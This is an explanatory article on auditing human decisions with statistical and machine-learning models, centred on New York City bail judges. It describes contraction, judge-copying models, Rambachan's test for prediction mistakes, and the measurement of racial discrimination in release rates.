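# When machine learning audits human judges, doctors and hiring managers

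## How a statistical model can check a human decision

An audit of human decisions compares people's choices with a statistical model's predictions, and with what later happened, to find errors, bias or inconsistency. Since about 2017, researchers have audited judges who decide on bail, doctors who order tests and read scans, and recruiters who choose candidates. The model may be a formula with a handful of inputs, or a machine-learning system that derives its own formula from many past cases. Most of these fields still expect a person to check the machine, so audits are also useful for measuring how sound that person's judgment is.

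### Bail, testing and hiring as predictions

In the United States, a judge decides where a defendant will wait for trial, usually within a day or two of the arrest. The judge can release the person on a promise to return, attach conditions, require money as security, or refuse release. By law, the judge must base this decision on a prediction of whether the defendant, if released, would skip court or (in most states) commit another crime, not on whether the defendant is guilty. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) chose bail for their New York City study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, because the decision depends on such a narrow prediction. The study combined the tools described below.

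*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge who sets money bail has not yet jailed anyone, since the defendant may or may not be able to pay. The judge is therefore predicting both the risk and the defendant's ability to pay, but researchers usually treat the decision as a single choice between release and jail.

A doctor deciding whether to test a patient with chest pain is making a forecast too. The test costs money and can carry risks, so it is worth doing only if there is a fair chance of finding disease. A recruiter has to predict how each applicant would do in the job. For many other decisions, a forecast of the outcome is not enough. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of whether to expand college scholarships, which depends on what effect a scholarship has, not just on who is likely to graduate. In bail decisions, the effect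 of jail is already known, because a jailed defendant can't flee, so the open question is how likely the defendant would be to flee if released.

Some notation, adapted from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, helps to keep the pieces apart.

| | Bail | Diagnostic testing | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, recorded facts | charge, criminal record, age | age, symptoms, past diagnoses | education, earlier jobs |
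| U, private information | demeanour in court | how ill the patient looks | manner in conversation |
| D, decision | release or jail | test or do not test | hire or reject |
| Y, outcome | misses court or appears | test finds disease or does not | does well in the job or does not |

The model's prediction is a function f(X) of the information it is given, X. The person also has other information, U, and is influenced by noise, ε, such as tiredness, mood or a striking but irrelevant detail, so their implicit prediction is g(X, U, ε). Audits are difficult largely because it is hard to tell U from ε. For example, a defendant's demeanour is part of U if it helps predict risk and part of ε if it doesn't, and neither the judge nor the auditor knows in advance which it is.

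### Clinical against statistical prediction

Comparisons of this kind are much older than machine learning. The earliest that Grove and Meehl knew of when they wrote *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) is a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each man were favourable. Prison psychiatrists, who made their own forecasts, were slightly better than this count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure.

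In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such studies in the book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" here means that an expert combines the facts mentally, and "statistical" or "actuarial" means that a formula combines them. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. In the passages reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl observed that nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and he declined to generalise as strongly as some colleagues. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl restated the case in *Science* in 1989, and by 1996 Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies. The formula was clearly ahead in 64 of them, the clinicians were ahead in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64.

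*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) returns to two rules that Meehl had set earlier for a fair comparison. The clinician and the formula should work from the same data, and the formula's success must not come from a chance fit with the cases used to build it. Researchers mostly kept the second rule but often broke the first, because the clinician had usually met the patient or the prisoner. The result is still clear if the formula wins, since it had less information, but if the clinician wins, nobody can tell whether better judgement or the extra information explains it.

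The rules govern what goes into a forecast, but they don't address two problems with the outcome. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the older literature largely ignored one and paid too little attention to the other.

Dawes and colleagues open their chapter with a parole study from Pennsylvania. Interviewers rated inmates for risk in 1977 and 1978, and the parole board then decided 743 cases. It granted parole in 84.7% of them and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. A year later, the ratings bore almost no relation to who had failed on parole (the largest correlation was 0.06), while a formula with three variables did modestly better (0.22). But the comparison covers only the people the board released. A little over a hundred inmates stayed in prison, nearly all on the interviewers' advice, so nobody could learn whether the interviewers had been right about them.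 If the interviewers had any skill at picking out the worst risks, this comparison could not have shown it.

The other problem is that decision-makers may have goals besides the outcome a formula predicts. Forecasting grades better than an admissions committee does not show that the committee chose badly, because it may have wanted more than good grades. This matters a good deal in hiring and admissions, but less in medical diagnosis, where the main goal is to be right. The psychologists could set both problems aside because they were asking which method of combining facts predicts better. An auditor who wants to say that a judge or recruiter is deciding badly has to address both.

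### Mistakes, noise and bias

*Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) distinguishes three faults in judges' decisions, and the same distinctions apply to doctors and recruiters.

A prediction mistake is a wrong decision that the information available at the time could have prevented. A bad outcome alone does not prove one. If a judge releases twenty people who each have a 5% chance of missing court, one of them probably will, even if the judge has done nothing wrong. Stronger evidence of a mistake is a judge freeing someone whose record resembles those of people who mostly fail to appear, while jailing someone whose record resembles those of people who nearly always appear.

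Noise is unwanted variation in decisions on similar cases, whether between two people or within one person from day to day. An auditor can detect it without data on outcomes. If two judges draw from the same pool of defendants and one releases far more of them, then for some defendants, release depends on which judge hears the case.

Bias is error or unequal treatment that runs consistently in one direction, for example against one racial group. One common test compares defendants whom a judge only just decided to release. If those in one group reoffend less often than those in another, the judge was holding the first group to a stricter standard.

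Bias and noise can occur separately. Judges might agree with one another perfectly and still misjudge the same defendants every time, while a judge who decided by coin toss would be very noisy but not biased against anybody.

### What stands in the way

The problem in the Pennsylvania study is now called selective labels, "label" being machine learning's term for a recorded outcome. When a judge jails a defendant, no one finds out whether that defendant would have come to court. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the problem in symbols, where D = 1 is the decision that allows the outcome to be observed, such as to release, test or hire. The auditor wants P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome Y given the recorded facts X. A model trained on past cases learns P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability among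 people whom somebody had already judged safe enough to release. For some groups, there may be no such cases. New Hampshire can hold people arrested for murder without bail, so data on released defendants there might include no murder cases, and a model trained on that data could only extrapolate to them.

Outcomes are missing only for the people a judge jailed, and the best audits make use of this. An auditor can work out what would have happened if the judge had jailed one more of the people who were released, because that person's conduct is on record and jail would have prevented any missed court date. The missing data are a problem only when the auditor asks what would have happened if the judge had released someone who was jailed.

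Omitted payoffs are legitimate goals of the decision maker that the predicted outcome leaves out. Kleinberg and colleagues explain them by comparing bail with sentencing. A model can predict reoffending for both, but a sentence also reflects retribution, deterrence and the offender's remorse, which no dataset measures. A judge who gives a long sentence to a low-risk offender therefore may not be making an error.

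An audit can go wrong when judges have information that the data omits. As a simplified example, suppose that some young defendants have gang tattoos, that the tattoos are a strong sign of risk, and that judges never release anyone who has one. The data doesn't record tattoos. The young defendants who were released behaved well, so a model trained on their outcomes rates all young defendants as safe. An auditor who trusted the model would wrongly accuse the judges of jailing harmless young people.

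Extra information can also make a decision worse. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe two hypothetical judges who see more than the model does. One uses the additional facts to correct the model's errors, while the other draws the wrong conclusion from them and would have decided better without them. From the outside, the two look the same because both disagree with the risk score.

Rambachan (2022) proves, in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, that an audit needs two assumptions to detect a judge's forecasting errors. It must name some facts, such as previously missed court dates, that matter to the judge only because they bear on risk, and it must limit how often the jailed defendants could have failed to appear if released. If either assumption is missing, every possible pattern of decisions is consistent with a judge who forecasts accurately, however much data the auditor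 has. Under both assumptions, the auditor can compare groups of defendants who are alike in everything the judge might care about for its own sake. If a released group failed to appear more often than a jailed group could have done even at the assumed upper limit, the judge has ranked the two groups' risk in the wrong order.

### From a risk score to a fair comparison

The first step is to build the model. A flexible model can fit a file of past cases almost perfectly by memorising chance patterns in it, a fault known as overfitting, and it will then do badly on new cases. Researchers therefore apply a modern form of Meehl's second ground rule: they divide the file at random, train the model on one part (the training data), and measure its performance only on the other (the held-out data).

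An accurate model does not by itself show that the humans are at fault. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even an excellent model could not improve on judges who already ranked defendants perfectly, while a rather poor one could improve on judges who released people at random. The relevant comparison is between the model's ranking and the ranking implied by the judges' decisions, which nobody can observe directly. A judge who frees a high-risk defendant may have misread the risk, or may have read it correctly and think that jail is justified only in extreme cases.

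Researchers can get around this problem by comparing strict decision makers with lenient ones. In many courts, cases go to whichever judge is on duty, and patients are assigned to doctors on hospital shifts in a similar way. Because this assignment is quasi-random, two judges in the same courthouse should see, on average, the same mix of people, including in traits the data leave out, such as tattoos. Researchers check that the recorded traits are balanced across judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment as what economists call an instrument, because it affects the decision without changing the person the decision is about.

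In an invented example, two judges in the same courthouse each see 100 similar defendants. One jails 10 and the other 30. A model trained on other cases estimates the risk of missing court for all 200 defendants, and the auditor sorts each judge's defendants by risk into five bands of 20.

| Risk band | Lenient judge jails | Missed court, among those the lenient judge released | Strict judge jails | Missed court, among those the strict judge released | Extra people the strict judge jails | The same 20 places, filled in order of risk |
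|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 5 | 9 of 15 | 11 | 5 of 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Second | 2 | 6 of 18 | 7 | 4 of 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle | 1 | 4 of 19 | 5 | 4 of 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 of 19 | 4 | 2 of 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Lowest | 1 | 1 of 19 | 3 | 1 of 17 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 22 of 90 | 30 | 16 of 70 | 20 | 20 |

If the strict judge differed from the lenient one only in having a lower bar for jail, the 20 extra people the strict judge jails should be the riskiest of those the lenient judge releases. That would mean all 15 in the highest risk band and five from the second. Instead, only six come from the highest band, and nine come from the bottom three. By the model's ranking, the strict judge is jailing lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk ones.

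The strict judge might answer that those nine gave warning signs in court that the model could not see. This can be checked against the outcomes, even without knowing what any particular jailed person would have done. Since the two groups of 100 are alike, the 20 extra jailings account for the fall in missed court dates from 22 to 16. So about 30% of those 20 people, or six, would have missed court, and that figure already reflects whatever the strict judge noticed in person.

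A researcher can take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and, on paper, jail the 20 with the highest scores. All 90 went free, so their conduct is on record. Nine of the 15 in the highest band missed court. If two of the five from the second band did too, jailing these 20 would have prevented 11 missed dates, compared with six for the strict judge's 20 jailings. Jailing about ten defendants from the highest band would have been enough to prevent six. Researchers call this exercise contraction because it shrinks the lenient judge's released group to the size of the strict judge's.

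If the lenient judge is unusually good at spotting trouble face to face, some of the credit for the 11 belongs to that judge and not to the scores. In that case, the people this judge released should behave better than people with the same scores whom the strict judge released. They do not in the example. In the highest band, 9 of 15 missed court under the lenient judge and 5 of 9 under the strict one. With 100 cases each, however, luck could explain most of these gaps, and real audits need many thousands. Omitted payoffs need a separate check. If the strict judge was really worried about violence, the auditor should repeat the analysis with violent re-arrests as the outcome.

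Contraction also cannot show what would have happened if the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed had been released. Any claim about releasing them depends on assumptions, and researchers usually try several, up to the worst case in which all ten would have failed to appear. Researchers are still developing the theory. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when the judge has information that the model lacks. Getting a single answer requires assuming that release is unrelated to risk once the recorded facts are taken into account, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release and some chance of jail.

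### A model of the judge

Another method addresses the noise in judges' decisions. The researcher trains a model to predict the judge's decision, D, from the recorded facts, instead of the outcome, Y. Every decision is on file, so selective labels do not interfere with the training. The model acts roughly like an average judge. The researcher ranks defendants by their predicted chance of release, simulates releasing them from the highest chance down until the total matches the number the real judges released, and compares the missed court dates in the two groups. Dawes described the idea in 1971 and called it judgmental bootstrapping.

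The copy could outperform the original judge even though its data don't include the defendant's face. When a judge departs from the copy's prediction, the cause must be something outside X, which means either U or ε. Judges should do better than the copy if they depart from it mainly because they know something useful, and worse if they depart mainly because of mood or an irrelevant detail, since averaging over thousands of decisions has removed such effects from the copy. Dawes and colleagues had similarly split expert judgement into a part that a weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce, a consistent remainder that experts might call intuition, and random unreliability. In the studies they reviewed, only the first part had any relation to the outcome.

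When a model trained to copy judges' decisions would release someone the real judge jailed, researchers can't observe how that person would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. They have to estimate it from similar defendants who went free, and test how much the result depends on that estimate. Outperforming the judges also doesn't show that the model is unbiased. It learned from their decisions, so if they consistently underrate one kind of risk or treat one group more harshly, it will do the same.

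## New York City bail judges and the risk they missed

New York City was unusually well suited to an audit of bail decisions. Under the law at the time, judges there were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, not the risk of new crimes. The city's courts make many bail decisions, and a rotating schedule largely determines which judge hears each case, so assignment is quasi-random.

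Kleinberg and colleagues started with about 1.46 million arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. Nearly half never needed a bail decision, for example because the case ended at the first hearing. That left 758,027 cases. The study counts each case as one defendant, so a person arrested twice counts twice. The judges already had a six-item checklist for assessing risk, so the study shows what a more flexible model could add to that simple one.

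The model was built from gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether the defendant has missed court before and whether the charge is a felony, and gives the same forecast to everyone on the same branch. Gradient boosting adds many small trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs were facts the judges also had, such as the criminal record and the current charge, and excluded race. The model predicted the probability that a defendant would fail to appear in court if released.

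The best-known figure from Kleinberg and colleagues, a 24.7% reduction in crime, is a reduction in missed court dates, which they call "crime" for short in their New York results.

### The riskiest defendants

The model put the riskiest 1% of defendants at a 62.6% chance of missing court, and judges released 48.5% of them. There is little evidence in the records that judges were picking out the safer half of the group using something they noticed in the courtroom. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, which by Kleinberg and colleagues' figures is about 3.6 times the average rate. Their rate of new crimes was 62.7% for offences of any kind and 4.8% for murder, rape or robbery.

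Everyone in this group was released, so nothing here had to be estimated. But this doesn't yet prove that the judges mispredicted the risk, because they may have seen it correctly and chosen to jail only people whose risk was even higher.

### Whom the stricter judges jailed

Judges may release risky defendants because they set a high bar for jail or because they rank defendants' risk poorly. To distinguish between these explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues compared stricter judges with more lenient ones, a method they called contraction. They sorted the judges into five groups by leniency and checked whether the additional defendants jailed by the stricter groups were the riskiest.

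Judges in the second most lenient group could have drawn all their additional jailings from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% of those jailings came from that 12.0%. The stricter groups showed a similar pattern.

Compared with the most lenient group, stricter judges raised the jailing rate by 13.0 percentage points and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of 6.3 points, or a 32.9% reduction with the full 13.0 points.

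Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risky defendants in person, and found that this did not explain the result.

### Releasing people the judges had jailed

A policy that used the model for every decision would also release some people whom judges had jailed, and the data lack outcomes for those people. Kleinberg and colleagues imputed them by giving each jailed defendant the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded facts. They used three separate sets of cases to train the model, impute outcomes and measure results, so that the model could not benefit from chance patterns shared by training and imputation.

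In the published version of the study, Kleinberg and colleagues report that ranking defendants by predicted risk could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed. Alternatively, the same ranking could cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed dates.

| Result | Size | Where the outcomes come from |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1%, among those judges released | 56.3% missed court | Court records |
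| Stricter judges' additional jailings | 18.7% fewer missed dates, against 32.9% in order of risk | Court records, if assignment to judges is as good as random |
| Everyone re-ranked, same jailing rate | Up to 24.7% fewer missed dates | Records for people the judges released, imputation for people they jailed |
| Everyone re-ranked, same rate of missed dates | Up to 41.9% fewer people jailed | The same mixture, with more imputation |

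The last figure depends most on imputation because it comes from releasing many more people than are newly jailed. If judges had jailed some of the people released for good reasons that the data omit, the imputed outcomes are too favourable and the true gain is smaller. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that imputation relies on a strong assumption, but they got qualitatively similar results when they repeated the simulation under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges might have seen. The evidence that judges misrank defendants is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the gain from replacing their rankings.

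Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated their New York analysis on 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban counties. Most of the states involved tell judges to consider public safety as well as flight risk, so the researchers trained the model to predict either a missed court date or a new arrest. They again found that judges released people who were predictably very risky, and their simulations suggested large gains.

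### A copy that did better than the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model of the judge, trained on past bail decisions instead of defendants' behaviour. In their simulation, the model beat the real judges by a wide margin.

Whatever made the judges depart from the copy's predictions must therefore have made their decisions worse on balance. Kleinberg and colleagues interpret these departures as noise, such as an overreaction to the defendant's appearance, whereas economists commonly assume that private information explains them.

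The researchers call this evidence suggestive, which seems about right. The simulation again relies partly on imputed outcomes. The result also shows only the net effect of what judges observe in the courtroom. They may learn useful things there but lose more by reacting to useless ones. A model trained to copy many judges together averages away both their disagreements with one another and each judge's own inconsistency. Both count as noise, but the model's success does not show how much there was of each.

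### A test that allows judges their own priorities

Contraction can make a judge's priorities look like prediction mistakes. Suppose a strict judge differs from a lenient one only in being tougher on defendants charged with violence, many of whom are unlikely to miss court. The strict judge will jail some people with low risk scores, which will look like misranking even if the judge's forecasts are perfect. Rambachan points out that reading the pooled New York results as prediction mistakes requires assuming that all the judges balance missed court dates against needless jailing in the same way, that this balance is the same for every kind of defendant, and that the judges all have equally good private information.

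Rambachan's test, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024, drops these assumptions and examines each judge separately. It allows the judge to have any priorities and any private information. The test still requires a list of the facts that may matter to the judge for their own sake, and a limit on how often jailed defendants would have missed court if released.

Take defendants who are alike in the listed facts, such as race and age, and sort them into bands by predicted risk. Let R(d) be the rate at which defendants released from band d missed court. Let J(d) be the highest rate at which defendants jailed from band d could have done so. For a judge who forecasts accurately,

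R(d) ≤ J(d′) for every pair of bands d and d′.

To see why, suppose that an accurate judge's cut-off for young white defendants is a 40% risk. The judge releases those whose risk, given everything visible in court, is no higher than 40%. The average risk in any released group then can't be above 40%, and the average in any jailed group can't be below it. Private information affects which defendants the judge releases, but it can't raise a released group's average risk above 40%.

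The limit J comes from comparing judges. In an invented example, lenient judges see 100 defendants from one band and jail 10, and 20 of the 90 they release miss court. Even if all 10 jailed defendants would also have missed court, the total would be at most 30. A stricter judge sees 100 similar defendants and jails 40, and 12 of the 60 released miss court. At most 18 of the 40 jailed defendants would therefore have missed court, so J is 45%. If half the defendants this judge releases from a higher band miss court, the judge fails the test, because half is more than 45%. Jailing more people from the higher band and fewer from the lower one would have served the judge's own priorities better, whatever they were.

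Rambachan ran the test on the 25 judges with the most cases. Each had decided at least 5,000 cases, and together they had decided 243,118. These are too few cases to compare defendants who match on every recorded fact. Even in the wider sample of 569,256 cases, which covers only Black and white defendants, reducing each fact to a yes-or-no answer leaves 134,062 combinations, with about four cases in each on average. Rambachan therefore grouped defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, using a model built from defendants whom other judges had released.

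The risk model is only moderately accurate. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who appeared, it rates the one who missed court as riskier about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes judges' misranking harder to detect, because risk bands that mix risky and safe defendants have similar average rates of missed court.

The table gives the results as numbers of judges out of 25.

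| Facts a judge may weigh for their own sake | Judges who fail, each tested alone | Judges who fail after correction for testing 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| Race | 12 | 6 |
| Race and age | 12 | 5 |
| Race and felony charge | 14 | 8 |

The last column is the most reliable because it corrects for running 25 tests. Without the correction, one or two judges could fail by bad luck even if all of them forecast accurately. With it, the chance of even one false accusation is about 5%. Allowing judges to weigh race rules out a deliberate preference for one race over another as an explanation for the failures, though it is not an endorsement of the practice. The number of failures can rise in the bottom row, even though judges there have more latitude than in the first two rows, because Rambachan rebuilt the risk bands for each version.

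Rambachan reports that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic prediction mistakes. More precisely, he finds this for at least five of the 25 busiest judges, out of 265 in the sample. Passing the test does not show that a judge forecasts well, because a judge can make many errors without producing a contradiction that the test would catch.

### Where the mistakes lie

Rambachan did the New York analysis with Jens Ludwig, who also worked on the earlier study. Their University of Chicago Crime Lab report, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024), gives a fuller account, including useful detail about the errors. The report and Rambachan's paper present the same analysis, so neither independently confirms the other.

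For every judge who failed, the clearest violation involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest of the ten risk bands. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the six middle bands, every judge passed. The judges' detectable mistakes were therefore in what should have been the easier cases, where defendants' records made them look very safe or very risky.

Wherever the estimates were precise enough to show the direction of the error, the judges underreacted to risk, acting as if the safest and riskiest defendants were more alike than they were. Rambachan measures this with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose one group has an 80% chance of missing court and another has a 20% chance. Their odds are 4 and 0.25, a ratio of 16. A judge who believes the chances are about 67% and 33% sees odds of about 2 and 0.5, a ratio of 4, which is a quarter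 of the true ratio.

Underreaction is a bias in the sense used here because it runs consistently in one direction. Kleinberg and colleagues had diagnosed noise, but the two findings are compatible. A judge who responds to irrelevant details will sometimes release very risky people and jail very safe ones, and so across thousands of cases will look like someone who sees too little difference between them. Inattention to the criminal record would have much the same effect. Rambachan's method measures how far a judge's implied beliefs are from the truth but does not identify the cause.

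Twelve judges failed when tested alone, a looser standard than the one behind the 20% figure. In the version of the analysis that lets judges weigh race and age, an estimated 31% or more of decisions by the median judge in this group were mistakes that no accurate forecaster could have justified. Across the 12 judges, this minimum ranged from 6% to 42%. By the median judge's own implied priorities, the mistakes did as much harm as a rise of about 10 percentage points in the share of defendants who go free and then miss court.

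### When a rule would improve on the judge

To test whether a formula should replace the judges who failed, Rambachan simulated a rule that jails or releases defendants according to their recorded facts. He scored the results by weighing missed court dates against jailings, and where outcomes were missing, he assumed the worst case consistent with the data.

Whether the rule improves on the judges' decisions depends on which ones it takes over. When it replaced the judges only for defendants in the lowest and highest risk bands, the result was never worse than the judges' decisions and, by this measure, was up to 20% better. Replacing the judges in every case could make the result up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight a policymaker gives to each kind of harm. Rambachan and Ludwig found that full replacement either brought no improvement or did worse than the judges over a broad middle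 range of weights on needless jailing.

A likely reason is that a rule applied to everyone discards what judges learn in court about defendants in the middle risk bands, where the tests found no mistakes. This qualifies the earlier simulations, in which the model ranked every defendant. The two sets of percentages are not comparable, because Rambachan reports a worst case and Kleinberg and colleagues do not. But the case for a rule is clearly stronger for defendants with extreme risk scores than for the rest.

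### How a judge might answer

A judge who failed the test could argue that the data omit a fact that affects both a defendant's risk and the judge's willingness to jail them. For example, a defendant who is the only carer for small children may be more likely to miss a court date, and a judge may also be more reluctant to send a parent to jail. If released defendants in the riskier bands were often people like this, a judge could fail the test while forecasting perfectly. Private information about risk alone is no defence, because the test already allows for any amount of it. Rambachan and Ludwig concede that an omitted fact could explain a failure, and use family circumstances as their own example. They describe a failure as evidence that the judge forecasts inaccurately, that the list of facts the judge cares about is incomplete, or both.

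This defence is possible, but it must explain why the failures persist when judges may also weigh age or the seriousness of the charge, and why the failures are concentrated at the two ends of the risk range.

Another defence is that some judges saw riskier defendants than their colleagues did, which would make the limit J wrong. Rambachan found that recorded traits were balanced across judges overall and in every subgroup except young Black defendants, so the results for that group call for some caution. As a check, Rambachan and Ludwig dropped the comparison between judges. They instead assumed that jailed defendants could have missed court at some multiple of the rate among released ones, and tried multiples of up to ten. A large fraction of the judges still failed under a range of these assumptions.

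New York judges might have worried about violence as well as court appearance, which would be an omitted payoff in a model that predicts only flight risk. Kleinberg and colleagues found no sign that the model's gains made the public less safe. Ranking defendants by flight risk alone also reduced every category of crime, and crimes other than failure to appear fell by 11.1%. Training the model on violent crime instead could cut murders, rapes and robberies by more than half without jailing more people. A suitably designed ranking could keep the gains while also narrowing racial disparities.

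When Rambachan and Ludwig broadened the outcome to include either a missed court date or a new arrest, at least 16 of the 25 judges failed their test, up from at least five under the narrower definition. The minimum fell back to five when they treated missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime as three separate concerns, to which a judge could give any relative weight.

To account for money bail, Rambachan reran the test, redefining the judge's choice as releasing the defendant outright or setting bail, and including the defendant's ability to pay in the forecast. At least 32% of the judges failed this version.

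### From the simulation to the courtroom

All these gains are hypothetical. Kleinberg and colleagues say that their figures show how much room there is for improvement, and that in practice a model would advise judges, who might not follow it. A federally funded policy digest of their work says that even a perfect model would change nothing if judges were unwilling to use it, and recommends pilots before any wider use.

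Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, among other uses, warning the judge when a defendant's risk is above a threshold set by the court. Rambachan's results support something like this, since a warning leaves decisions about defendants in the middle of the risk range to the judge. But it would address only half of the problem. The same judges also erred about the safest defendants, and in those cases it would be useful to tell them that jail is unnecessary.

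How judges would respond to a risk score has to be studied separately, and they may respond to more than the information it provides. In a study of bail recommendations, Albright found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases, apparently in part because judges could expect less blame if the defendant went on to offend. A simulation that treats a risk score purely as information would miss this effect.

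The law has also changed since the most recent case in the New York data, which dates from 2013. A state reform passed in 2019 ended money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies from January 2020, though later amendments gave judges back some of their discretion. Many of the defendants in these studies would therefore no longer face the same decision. Where the law now rules out bail, judges can't jail safe defendants by setting bail they can't pay, so that error should be less common. But judges also can't use bail to hold risky defendants on those charges, however accurate the forecast. Rambachan and Ludwig leave open how far their results apply to the decisions judges still make.

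## Race and facial appearance in bail decisions

Between November 2008 and November 2013, New York City judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. The gap could mean that judges treat similar people differently, that the two groups differ in risk, or both. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, worked out how much of the gap each explanation accounts for, using 595,186 cases from the same five years that Kleinberg and colleagues studied.

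### Why a raw gap can mislead

Arnold and colleagues give a simple example. A judge sees two groups of 100 defendants each. If released, 25 people in the first group and 75 in the second would commit misconduct, meaning they would miss court or face a new arrest. In both groups, the judge releases 80% of the people who would not commit misconduct and 20% of those who would. The judge therefore releases 65 people from the first group and 35 from the second, a gap of 30 percentage points, even though people who would behave the same way have the same chance of release in either group.

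The usual remedy is to compare defendants with similar charges and criminal records. This doesn't account for differences in risk that the records miss, and it can also hide discrimination. Suppose a judge is harsher on possession of crack than of powdered cocaine, that the type of cocaine doesn't predict misconduct, and that Black defendants face the crack charge more often. Comparing only people with the same charge would hide this unequal treatment. In New York, the gap was 6.8 points among defendants in the same court at the same time and 5.2 points after adjusting for charge and record, but neither number measures discrimination.

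### Estimating risk by race

What Arnold and colleagues want to know is the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants with equal misconduct potential, meaning those who would behave in the same way if released. Because of selective labels, nobody can observe this potential in the people judges jailed. But the calculation doesn't require it for each person. It needs only μ, the share of each racial group who would commit misconduct if released:

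release rate among those who would behave = (share of the group released and well behaved) ÷ (1 − μ)

release rate among those who would not = (share of the group released and guilty of misconduct) ÷ μ

Defendants are assigned to judges quasi-randomly, so if a judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's Black defendants would be the rate for Black defendants in general. No judge releases everybody, but several come fairly close. To estimate μ, Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, separately by race, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. The table applies the formulas to their citywide counts.

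| | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released (μ) | 34.6% | 43.6% | |
| Released, among those who would behave | 85.5% | 83.1% | 2.4 points |
| Released, among those who would not | 59.4% | 52.4% | 7.0 points |
| Weighted average of the two release rates | 75.3% | 71.0% | 4.2 points before rounding |

The average uses the same weights for both races, which removes the difference in risk. The remaining 4.2 points are 62% of the 6.8-point gap, and this 62% figure is the source of the often-quoted "two-thirds". Extending the trend with a straight line or a simple curve gives 79%.

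The exact share therefore depends on the extrapolation, but the evidence that unequal treatment exists is stronger. Arnold and colleagues also considered a release rate of 90% and allowed for every possibility about the remaining 10%, from all of them behaving to none. The gap was still between 3.5 and 7.3 points. They estimate that 87% of judges treated Black defendants less favourably, and that closing the gap would have meant releasing about 2,609 more Black defendants a year.

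This measure is about effects and corresponds to what American law calls disparate impact, where a practice harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the decision maker intended.

### Racial bias and statistical discrimination

A judge could produce such a gap by holding Black defendants to a stricter standard, out of hostility or because of a mistaken stereotype. Economists call this racial bias. Under statistical discrimination, the judge applies one standard to everyone and forecasts risk accurately, but uses race, or something correlated with it, to make the forecast. A Black defendant who would have behaved well is then treated more harshly because of the group's higher average risk. Bail judges are not allowed to discriminate in this way either, even when race helps predict risk.

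To separate the two, Arnold and colleagues built a model in which each judge receives an imperfect signal of a defendant's risk and releases anyone below a cut-off. They found evidence of both. White defendants whom judges only just released had a 65.1% chance of misconduct, compared with 57.6% for Black defendants who were only just released, so judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard. The 7.5-point difference has a standard error of 3.8 points, which puts it close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

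Average risk was also 5.0 points higher among Black defendants in this model, which worked against them. The judges' signals about Black defendants were about 30% less precise, but this worked in their favour. When a judge knows little about an individual, an accurate forecast stays close to the group average, which was well below the level of risk at which judges jailed people.

These forces interact, so no fixed fraction of the gap can be attributed to bias. The total gap in the model is 4.7 points. When the researchers simulated removing racial bias by releasing more Black defendants, the gap reversed to 4.2 points against white defendants. When they instead released fewer white defendants, the gap nearly vanished. When they removed bias and also equalised the precision of the signals, the difference in average risk alone produced a gap of 3.9 to 6.2 points against Black defendants.

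This analysis requires more assumptions than the 4.2-point estimate, but it shows a weakness in the common test that compares defendants whom judges came close to detaining but released. The test can detect racial bias, but a judge who passes it may still release white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential at different rates.

### Ranking defendants by risk

Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether their risk ranking would put more Black and Hispanic people in jail. They had withheld race and ethnicity from the model, but other inputs could be correlated with both. Minority defendants made up 88.9% of the people judges jailed, and would have made up 90.1% if the ranking had been used to jail the same number of people. The Black share rose by a few points and the Hispanic share fell, but both changes were small relative to the sampling variability.

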